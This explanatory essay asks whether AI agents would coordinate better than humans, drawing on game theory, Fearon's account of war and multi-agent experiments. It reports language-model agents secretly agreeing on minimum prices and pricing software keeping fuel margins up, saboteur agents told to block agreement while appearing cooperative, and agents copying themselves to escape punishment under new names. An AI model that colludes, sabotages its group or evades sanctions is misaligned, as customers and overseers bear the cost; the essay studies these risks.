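# Would AI agents coordinate better than humans, and would they build an overseer to enforce shared rules?

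## What is a coordination failure?

A coordination failure is an outcome that every agent involved likes less than another outcome they could have reached together. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. AI agents are usually language models that can use tools such as a calendar or a code repository. Human coordination failures include fishing fleets depleting the fish they all depend on. Coordination failures now also occur in groups of AI agents.

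In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a laboratory where 4 to 16 researchers each hand an agent a queue of computing jobs to run overnight. The jobs share one budget that is too small to run them all, so somebody has to decide which matter most. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model produces), but the budget was 100 million. When a single agent running Claude Opus 5 served all the researchers, it completed work worth 64% of the best achievable total. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents reached 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 32%, 12% and 2% in the same three arrangements.

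These figures are totals, so one researcher may have done well out of the scramble even though the total was low. But with 70% of the achievable value unrealized, there were probably many plans that every researcher would have preferred.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes such situations with payoffs. A payoff is a number that shows how much an agent likes an outcome. It need not represent money or a selfish goal, so an agent that raises funds for a charity has payoffs too. In the best-known game, two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is A's payoff and the second is B's.

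| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A more whatever B does, so it is A's dominant action. The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium ("equilibrium" for short), a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. But both agents would prefer to cooperate together, since each would then get 2. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off.

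Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma around 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor tells each of two prisoners that he will go free if he confesses and the other stays silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to have a reason to defect. It doesn't have to predict or distrust the other player. On this standard analysis, a more intelligent agent in the same position has no more reason to cooperate than a less intelligent one.

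No Pareto improvement on the outcomes 3, 0 and 0, 3 is possible, because any other outcome would leave the agent who gets 3 worse off. When one agent exploits another, the result may be unfair, but it is not a coordination failure in the sense used here.

Agents can fall into this trap even when they want nearly the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, which is also what its users care about, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Its partner's best response is then 5, which gives the partner 9, and the agents keep undercutting each other until both choose 0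 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. With enough quality levels, the same bonus becomes arbitrarily small relative to the quality at stake, yet the agents still end up at 0, even though either agent's goals, examined alone, would look almost exactly right.

### Trust and convention

Coordination can fail even when no one is tempted to defect. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag, worth 3 to each, only if both go after it. Either can catch a hare, worth 2, without help. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium for the same reason, even though it leaves both worse off.

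The hunters lack assurance about each other's choices. A hunter who thinks the other will join with probability p expects a payoff of 3p from hunting the stag and is certain of 2 from hunting the hare, so the stag is worth trying only if p is above two-thirds. The textbook chapter *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions* compares the game to group work that succeeds only if everyone pitches in. Coordination is harder in larger groups. With four hunters, all needed and each deciding independently, the chance that all three others join must exceed two-thirds, so each must be about 87% likely to join. Talking helps more in this game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A hunter who promises to hunt the stag wants to keep the promise if the others believe it, whereas an agent that promises to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains by breaking its word.

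Choosing a side of the road needs even less trust. The philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention on this kind of game. In the version in *Convention for One Thought* (2026), two players choose between two options, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Both ways of matching are equilibria, and neither is better. A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention, since driving on the left would have worked as well. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, even though everybody does them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) observes. Nobody has to propose a convention for one to form, as in David Hume's example of two men in a boat who start rowing in time without any spoken agreement.

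Agents can fail to coordinate when each follows a good rule but their rules differ. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, following American rules, and another to move left, following Indian ones. When paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

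### Larger groups

The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to any number of agents. Each of N agents starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c_i of it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor α, and all N agents split it equally, whether or not they gave anything:

payoff of agent i = (e − c_i) + α · Σc / N, where 1 < α < N

Here Σc is the sum of all contributions. Take four agents with 10 units each and α = 2. If all four give everything, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each agent gets 20. If one keeps its 10, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each agent gets 15, so the agent that gave nothing ends up with 15 + 10 = 25.

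| Agents giving all 10 units | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

Each unit an agent puts in the pot returns 2 units to the group but only α/N, here one half, to that agent. An agent therefore gains 5 by keeping its 10 units, whatever the others do. If every agent keeps its units, each ends with 10 instead of the 20 it would have if all contributed. The dilemma exists only when α is between 1 and N. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total, and above N, each giver gets back more than it puts in. Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each agent gains by not cooperating but all would gain if all cooperated. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one, which serves its user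 well until everyone has such an assistant.

Outside a textbook, the payoffs aren't given, so it can be hard to tell an avoidable loss from one caused by scarcity. To separate the two, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, computed a plan for the whole group. Under scarcity, four copies of a language model ran down an energy reserve that all four would need later, while the computed plan kept the reserve healthy under the same conditions.

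### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together, like the two driving models. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. This definition is broader than the everyday one, since it covers overfishing without any open dispute as well as wars and lawsuits. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although others want them to compete, usually in secret and at somebody else's expense.

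The division matters because more capable AI may reduce some of these problems and not others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can adjust, and none of them has a reason to lie. The same reasoning doesn't apply to conflict and collusion, since a more capable agent may just be better at pursuing its own side's interest.

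Real cases can fit more than one category. The researchers in the simulated laboratory had different goals, so their agents' poor performance would count as a conflict. But Paliskara and colleagues also gave the Claude teams an extra agent as leader. Even when the leader could only advise, teams of four and eight whose leader was told to rank jobs by value did better than the single agent serving everyone. Advice doesn't change the researchers' interests, so much of the loss in those teams looks like miscoordination that arose because nobody took charge of the ranking.

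Cooperation within a group can harm people outside it, as when sellers collude to keep prices high. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices up. The two sellers had escaped a Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from payoffs of 1, 1 to 2, 2, but their customers paid for it. AI agents based on language models also collude readily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing experiments in which agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A claim that agents "coordinate well" is therefore incomplete until it is clear whose payoffs count.

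Developers cannot easily train agents for one good outcome without putting another at risk. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to defer to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely, while training them to compete may lead to conflict and attempts to gain power over other agents.

### From convention to overseer

Agents can hold one another to a pattern of behaviour in several ways, and the laboratory with the shared budget illustrates the differences. If the agents submit their jobs in alphabetical order of their users' names, simply because any order is better than none, they are following a convention. The convention needs no enforcement as long as each agent does best by going along with the others.

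A norm is a shared rule that other agents disapprove of or punish each other for breaking. "Do not cancel another user's job" could be one. An agent may well gain by cancelling a rival's job, so there has to be a sanction, which is a penalty or reward that offsets the gain. The sanction may be as mild as other agents refusing to help next time.

A contract is an explicit agreement between particular parties on particular terms, such as that Nadia's agent waits tonight and Omar's agent waits tomorrow. Hume argued, against Thomas Hobbes, that a contract cannot be what first brings people under common rules, because promising is itself a convention. Bertrand Russell made a similar point about language when he mocked the idea of speechless elders meeting to agree on the word for a cow. Language models at least begin with human language and a large record of human promises, but Anthropic warns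 that inheriting the content of that history does not necessarily give them the disposition to act on it.

An institution is a set of rules and roles that outlasts any single bargain or member and determines who may decide, who judges disputes and who imposes sanctions. Courts are institutions, and so would be a standing committee that divides the laboratory's budget each month. An overseer is a system that watches agents and enforces agreed rules on them. It may be part of an institution, and it differs from a mediator, which makes decisions that agents hand over to it.

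In the public goods game, an agent gains 5 by keeping its 10 units, so an overseer could make contributing the better choice with a penalty above 5, if the penalty were certain to be applied. If the overseer catches only half of those who hold back, the penalty must exceed 10. Without an overseer, the agents could punish one another, but punishing takes effort, and each would prefer to leave it to the rest. An agent that keeps the rules but leaves the punishing to others is called a second-order free rider. An overseer would do the punishing for them, but the agents would then have to worry about who controls it. In one version of the laboratory experiment, only the leader had the tools to change jobs. This made the leader similar to an overseer, but the experimenters had created the role. Agents that wanted to create their own overseer would have to agree on its rules and powers.

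Better reasoning could make AI agents either more or less prone to coordination failures than humans. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times, the players did not defect in every round, although strict logic recommends it. A player loses nothing by defecting in the last round, so there is no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. John Nash remarked that one could not expect people to reason backwards through a hundred moves. The two players may have earned more because of this limit than they would have with perfect logic. If AI agents do face the same dilemmas, it is also an open question whether they would agree on common rules and on an enforcer that each of them would prefer to having none.

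## Which coordination problems come from human limits, and which would any agents face?

We can sort the causes of coordination failure by imagining the same situation with perfect reasoners in place of people. A perfect reasoner never miscalculates, forgets or loses its temper, and it always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Failures that would disappear come from human limits. The rest come from the situation, so AI agents would face them too unless they could change the situation, for example by proving facts that people can only assert.

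In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) applied this test to war. Leaders may fight because they are irrational, or because soldiers and citizens suffer the harm while the leaders enjoy the benefits. Fearon set both explanations aside and asked why rational leaders who take all the harm into account would ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. The same puzzle arises with strikes and lawsuits, and it would arise with AI agents that sabotage each other's work.

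### The limits of human minds

The table lists six human limits that hinder coordination and how an AI agent might address each. Present language models don't have all of these abilities.

| Human limit | How it blocks coordination | What an AI agent could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow speech | People act before they have heard everyone's plans | Exchange detailed plans in seconds | Reasons to mislead the others |
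| Small memory | People forget who broke a promise | Keep exact records | Acts that nobody recorded |
| Misjudgement | People overrate their own chances | Calculate more carefully | Disagreement between agents with different information |
| Anger | People refuse good offers or retaliate for too long | Act without anger | Threats that an agent makes because they pay |
| Unreadable intentions | People have to guess whom to trust | Show its code, or let others test a copy | Code that nobody can interpret |
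| Weak self-control | People break promises they still want to keep | Follow a fixed plan | Promises that the agent gains by breaking |

Misjudgement has the clearest link to war. Fearon discusses the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who blamed many wars on excessive optimism, which he traced to patriotic fervour and to leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Even calm analysts with the same facts about weapons and tactics may make different forecasts because the problem is too complex for them. Fearon attributes this to bounded rationality, a limited ability to work out what the evidence implies. More capable AI agents would probably make fewer such errors.

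The problem of leaders who don't suffer from their own wars doesn't depend on poor reasoning. An AI agent that serves one company may also harm everyone else, however well it reasons.

Some human limits help people cooperate. An angry person may punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off, and expecting this may deter people from cheating. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) adds that human negotiators often don't know what the best available deals look like. This gives them a reason to explore and to accept any deal both sides find acceptable, whereas negotiators who can see every possible deal may each hold out for their favourite. Fear of losses also makes people more willing to settle. More capable agents may lack these limits, so better reasoning could lead to more stalemates in some negotiations.

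### Opposed incentives

Perfect reasoners still defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Copying an agent doesn't remove the conflict if the copies serve different users. Even identical agents can fail to coordinate, as four copies of one language model did when they drained a shared energy reserve.

Speed and exact records help more when the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, and after each round they play another with probability d. Each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of 2 + 2d + 2d² + ..., or 2/(1 − d). An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating does at least as well as defecting if d is at least one half. AI agents could play many rounds in a short time, and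 accurate logs would stop disputes about who defected first. But this strategy works only if the agents expect to meet again and can recognise each other when they do.

### Private information

Fearon starts by observing that the costs of war leave room for a deal. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share of the prize lies between p − c_A and p + c_B, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. This range exists whenever war is costly, the sides can divide the prize, and neither side is risk-seeking.

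He found three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on a deal within the range. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

Private information can cause a war even when both sides reason perfectly. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each side loses 5 by going to war. A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only A knows which. It wins a war with probability 0.9 if strong and 0.6 if weak, so a strong A expects 90 − 5 = 85 from war and a weak A expects 60 − 5 = 55. B makes one offer, which A can accept or answer with war. Suppose also that A accepts an offer equal to what it expects from war.

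| B's offer to A | If A is strong | If A is weak | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | A accepts, B keeps 15 | A accepts, B keeps 15 | 15 |
| 55 | A fights, B expects 10 − 5 = 5 | A accepts, B keeps 45 | 25 |

B can always avoid war by offering A 85, but it does better on average by offering 55, so a rational B accepts a 50% chance of war. B would make the safe offer only if it thought A was more than 75% likely to be strong. If B had known that A was strong, it would have conceded up to 95, and A would have accepted any share above 85, so they could have avoided war.

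A can't solve the problem by telling B that it is strong. A would say the same if it were weak, since a successful bluff would raise its share from 55 to 85, so B learns nothing from the claim. Fearon shows that this holds more generally when talk has no direct consequences and the sides have no reputation to protect.

Leaders faced this problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but the warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. States can make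 a warning more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but this may itself bring war closer.

A neutral negotiator would not be enough in the example either. Without proof of A's strength, a settlement that always keeps the peace must give A at least 85 of the prize of 100 whether A is strong or weak, because a weak A can claim whatever a strong A claims. B would then get at most 15, which is less than the 20 it can expect from going to war without knowing A's strength, since it wins a quarter of the time on average and loses 5 by fighting.

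### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a similar problem affects ordinary trade. Their theorem concerns one seller who owns a single indivisible item and one buyer. Both care only about their expected gain, and each knows privately what the item is worth to them. The two values are independent, each may fall anywhere within a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so that a sale might or might not be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no trading procedure can have all of the following properties:

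- A sale takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

The seller gains by overstating the item's value and the buyer by understating it, so some worthwhile sales fall through. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, a sale would be worthwhile half the time. The best procedure that meets the last three conditions allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. Sales then happen about 28% of the time and produce about 84% of the possible gain.

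The theorem doesn't apply if both sides already know that a sale is worthwhile. If the seller's value is always below 50 and the buyer's is always above 60, they can trade at 55. None of the theorem's conditions depends on how quickly or cleverly the traders think, so it covers AI agents as well as people. AI agents could avoid its result only by changing a condition, and the most promising one to change is that neither side can verify the other's value.

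### Revealing information on conditions

Being able to prove a fact is sometimes enough to give an agent a reason to reveal it. If A can let inspectors measure its strength, B may take a refusal as a sign of weakness, so a strong A has a reason to allow the inspection. In the example, though, B would then offer a strong A exactly 85, which is what A could expect from war. If the inspection left A even slightly worse off, A would rather fight.

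Binding promises make disclosure more attractive. Suppose B commits to give A 88 if the inspectors find A strong and 58 if they find A weak. In either case, A gets 3 more than it would from B's gamble, and B's average rises from 25 to 27. A and B share the 5 units that war would have destroyed on average.

But an inspection may also expose a weakness that a rival could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army has a weak point in one of two places. A rival would gain from a surprise attack on the weak point but would lose more by attacking the wrong place, so it attacks neither unless it knows which is weak. Inspectors who measure the army's strength would also discover the weak point, so the country may refuse inspection even though its secrecy leads to war.

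In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, the remedy is to disclose information conditionally. Each agent submits a device that checks the other agents' devices before it reveals anything or chooses an action. The country's device would open the army to inspection only if the rival's device ruled out a surprise attack and committed to an acceptable division of the territory. Otherwise, the country would reveal nothing and punish the rival.

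DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach any efficient outcome (one where no agent can be made better off without making another worse off) in equilibrium, if each agent expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered agents that could bind their actions but could not prove their private information. Those agents could reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that such outcomes may all be inefficient.

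The result describes an ideal that no present AI system or human institution reaches. The main difficulty in using code-reading to reduce mistrust is that an agent has to show that the code it shares is the code that controls it. Sharing the code may also reveal the private information before the other side has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could send copies of themselves into a sealed computing environment to inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to release. If a copy tried to take out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

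An AI agent with inspectable code could send a copy of itself to be searched and then erased, which people cannot do with their minds. This helps most with information that the code contains, such as the lowest offer the agent would accept. Agents would still need inspectors or trustworthy sensors to check facts about the outside world, such as the size of a weapons stockpile.

### Inability to commit

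Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated meetings don't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate later.

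States face the same problem when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 5 by fighting, and that whoever attacks first wins 60% of the time. Each side then expects 55 from a surprise attack, and no peaceful split of 100 can give both sides that much. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason in such extreme terms, since European states had lived at peace for years with the weapons they used in 1914. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages shrink the set of deals that will hold, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

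Commitment also fails when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 this year and another next year. If they fight, the winner takes both prizes and each side loses 5. A would win 30% of the time this year but 90% next year. If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 5 = 135. If it waits, it can get at most 105: up to 100 this year, and next year only the 5 that it could then expect from war. B therefore attacks now, even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack. A would rather give B 140 over the two years, since that would leave A with 60, while it expects only 55 from war. But at least 40 of the 140 would have to come next year, when A will have no reason to give B more than 5.

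For AI agents, copying could make these problems better or worse. An agent with backups in several places has less to fear from a first strike. But an agent that can run thousands of new copies may also gain strength much faster than a state can, which would give its rivals a reason to attack before it grows stronger. Fearon notes that a rising state may prevent an attack by giving up a source of its new strength. An AI agent could do the same by accepting a limit on its computing power, if others could check that it obeyed.

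The remaining cause on Fearon's list is an indivisible prize, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He considers it the weakest of the three, because rivals can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for instance, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because a lottery for the throne works only if the loser accepts the result.

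### Bargaining or enforcement?

Users of the forum LessWrong debated the same point in 2019. The post that started the debate, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, predicted that AIs would coordinate much more easily than humans, for instance by merging into one agent. A commenter objected that a big obstacle to human cooperation is bargaining over how to split the gains, and that AIs would have to bargain too. The post's author replied that enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Everyone in a large company might like to end shirking, office politics and needless paperwork, but no one can enforce an agreement to stop. Academics can more easily enforce an agreement to reward published papers than one to reward work on the most important problems.

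The commenter gave two children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war as cases where bargaining is the obstacle, but then reconsidered war. If both sides had common knowledge of who would win, they could skip the fighting, so AIs better at establishing such knowledge would have fewer wars.

The author answered with an example in which countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same 0.9 chance of taking over B. But if A lost the roll, it could still go to war, so B's chance of being conquered would rise from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could seize the compensation after taking over. B therefore has little reason to accept either deal, even though both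 sides know the exact odds.

The die roll shows that agreement about the odds is not enough, but the author thought easier enforcement alone would probably reduce coordination costs greatly. That may be true in companies, where people often know what a better arrangement would look like, but it isn't true in every conflict. In the earlier example with the strong or weak A, B would still make the offer that leads to war half the time, even if both sides could keep any deal perfectly. Enforcement would prevent that war only if the sides could also prove A's strength.

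Another commenter doubted that greater intelligence would make the truth easier to establish, because agents might get better at deceiving as fast as they get better at detecting deception.

### Unreliable messages

Agents with identical goals and nothing to hide can still fail to coordinate if their messages may not arrive. In the two-generals problem, two armies camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published the problem in 1975 with gangsters instead of generals.

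General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, but doesn't know whether it arrived. B sends a confirmation, but then doesn't know whether A received it. No number of confirmations can guarantee that they attack together. Suppose a plan did guarantee this, using the smallest possible number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The receiver must then also attack either way, because the plan guarantees a joint attack. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the smallest possible number.

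Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, attribute the failure to the generals' lack of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one of these levels of knowledge, but the generals need all of them to guarantee a joint attack.

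The higher levels can matter in practice. If Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, each sees the other's mud and knows that somebody is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Their father then tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. If he asks whether they can prove that they are muddy themselves and both say no, each can work out that their own forehead is muddy. They couldn't have worked this out if he had told each of them separately and in secret.

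Halpern and Moses proved that when messages can always fail, communication cannot create any common knowledge that would not have arisen without it. Even when every message arrives, uncertainty about the exact delivery time is an obstacle, because everyone in the group has to acquire common knowledge at the same instant. They concluded that practical computer networks can't strictly achieve common knowledge, and faster messages do not change this.

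Agents can get around this result in several ways. Agents that share a clock have common knowledge of the time, and processors that read the same memory can have common knowledge of its contents. Designers can also give every agent the same information before it starts work, just as all licensed drivers learn what a red light means. Copying makes this easy for AI agents, at least if they know that the others are copies with the same instructions. Agents can also settle for a weaker guarantee, such as one that everyone will act within a fixed period. Halpern and Moses show that this is achievable in many cases of interest.

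Whether near-certainty is good enough depends on how the agents communicate. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) imagined two players who need to match their actions to circumstances that only one can observe. In a version with generals, Ann knows whether today is a good day to attack, and Ben doesn't. Good days are less common than bad ones. Both earn 2 if they attack together on a good day or stay home together on a bad day. An attacker whose partner stays home loses 3, and all other results are worth 0. On good days, Ann's computer automatically sends Ben's a message. The computers then confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing, and each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

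On a bad day, Ann stays home, since attacking can't earn her more. If Ben gets no message, the day is probably bad, so he stays home too. If the day is good but Ann's computer receives no confirmation, either her message failed or Ben's confirmation did. The chance that hers failed is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 50.3%, because Ben's could fail only if hers had arrived. Ben stays home if hers failed, so her expected payoff from attacking is at most 0.497 × 2 − 0.503 × 3, or about −0.5, and she does better to stay home. If Ben has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, he faces the same odds about Ann. The same reasoning applies at every step, so they never attack, even after fifty confirmations.

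If Ann's computer sends one message and Ben's sends no confirmation, they can coordinate. Ann attacks on good days, since she expects 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95, and Ben attacks whenever he receives the message, so they succeed on 99% of good days. Agents that can check each other's knowledge without limit may therefore do worse than agents that agree to stop checking. *Faulty Communication* shows that the problem persists with more realistic message timing and can arise with more than two players.

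AI agents can easily send several copies of a message. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that three copies all fail is one in a million. This makes unreliable messages one of the easier problems to manage, provided the agents also agree on when to act without further confirmation.

### Several equilibria and different starting beliefs

When there are several equilibria and nobody minds which one the group chooses, such as which side of the road to drive on, fast communication nearly always solves the problem. Copies of one model may not need to talk, since they are likely to make the same guess. Agents that prefer different equilibria may still disagree about what division is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that superhuman versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding the Cuban Missile Crisis, because bargaining skill doesn't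 determine which of several reasonable agreements both sides will accept.

Agents may also start from different priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. Fearon assumes that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimates, but this follows only if their priors agree. Suppose A believes it would win a war over a prize worth 100 with probability 0.9, B puts A's chance at 0.6, and war costs each side 5. A will accept no less than 85 and B will concede no more than 65, so no deal is better than war for both, even though each may have reasoned correctly from its prior.

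An AI system's priors could depend on the random initial values of its neural network or on the opponents it met in training. More evidence would often bring two systems' beliefs closer together, but evidence about how an opponent would respond to a threat may be scarce until someone makes one. Copies of a system would mostly share priors, but systems from different developers might not, and one might mistake the other's serious threat for a bluff.

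### Reasons AI agents may coordinate worse

Some traits that could help AI agents coordinate could also make cheating easier. Another commenter in the 2019 discussion pointed out that people are easy to punish because their bodies make it hard to hide from a government. Bodies also make it hard to stay anonymous. A program that can copy itself to any computer might break an agreement and carry on elsewhere under a new name.

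Exact records don't help when nobody can connect them to the agent that broke its word, and this can make cooperation much harder to sustain. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperation was worthwhile if the chance of another round was at least one half. If a defector has a chance h of returning under a new name that others trust, the required chance of another round rises to 1/(2 − h). It is two-thirds if half of all defectors escape in this way, and if all of them do, cooperation is never worthwhile.

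How serious this is depends on what the agents need. An AI agent without a body still needs computers, electricity and usually an account with somebody, so whoever controls these can punish it. Other agents can refuse to trust a newcomer until it has paid a deposit or built up a record. These measures would work less well against an agent that has found computers its partners can't trace.

The same commenter argued that AIs could find each other harder to predict than humans do, because their goals and ways of thinking could vary much more. Humans at least share a biology and many needs. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) questions whether AI agents could overcome this by reading each other's code, which it compares to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise a related concern that independently trained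 neural networks may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers have planned for it.

The 2019 post's author replied to such doubts that AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution has, that some of these should be far better at coordination than humans, and that competition would favour them. A critic objected that evolution also rewards those who benefit from cooperation without contributing. The author agreed that unconditional cooperators would not spread, and explained that he meant agents that could ensure cooperation was mutual. Competition would favour such agents only if they could recognise cheats and stop them from returning under another name, which may be harder among programs than among people.

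## How well do today's AI agents work together?

Many failures among today's AI agents don't come from conflicting interests. Some groups fail even though every member wants the same result, or no member cares which result the group picks. Other groups have finished mathematical projects that experts expected to take years. Much of the difference comes from how people or agents divided the work and whether the agents could check one another's results.

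### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of language-model agents a simple joint task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent benefits from one number over another. In each round, every agent sends all the others a proposal with a short reason, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop. The group succeeds if all its members then hold the same number and it was one of the starting numbers. It fails if they stop while still disagreeing, or if 50 rounds pass without enough votes to stop.

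All the agents saw the same proposals, so they could have succeeded almost at once if they had all followed the same fixed rule, such as adopting the lowest number. But nobody had given them a rule. Of 600 runs without saboteurs, only 41.6% succeeded. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. The agents usually failed by running out of time rather than by stopping on different numbers.

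Both models were small, with about 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The strongest models probably have far more. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, so these rates are a poor guide to how better models would do.

In some runs, the instructions warned that the group might contain malicious agents, although it contained none. With this warning, the larger model succeeded in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long to agree. An agent that suspects the others has a reason to wait for more evidence before it votes to stop. Waiting probably hurt these groups, since delay was the main way to lose this game.

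### Byzantine agreement

Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four saboteurs into groups with eight honest agents. The saboteurs had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one made the success rate collapse, though the groups rarely settled on a bad number. As before, they mostly ran out of time. The voting rule made sabotage easier. With four saboteurs, the eight honest agents are exactly two-thirds of the group, so if the saboteurs keep voting to continue, the game can't end until all eight vote to stop in the same round.

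Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine agreement" for agreement among agents when some of them may be liars. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, who imagined generals of the Byzantine army trying to agree on a plan when some of them are traitors. Unlike in the two-generals problem, where messages may get lost, every message arrives, but a traitor may send different messages to different generals.

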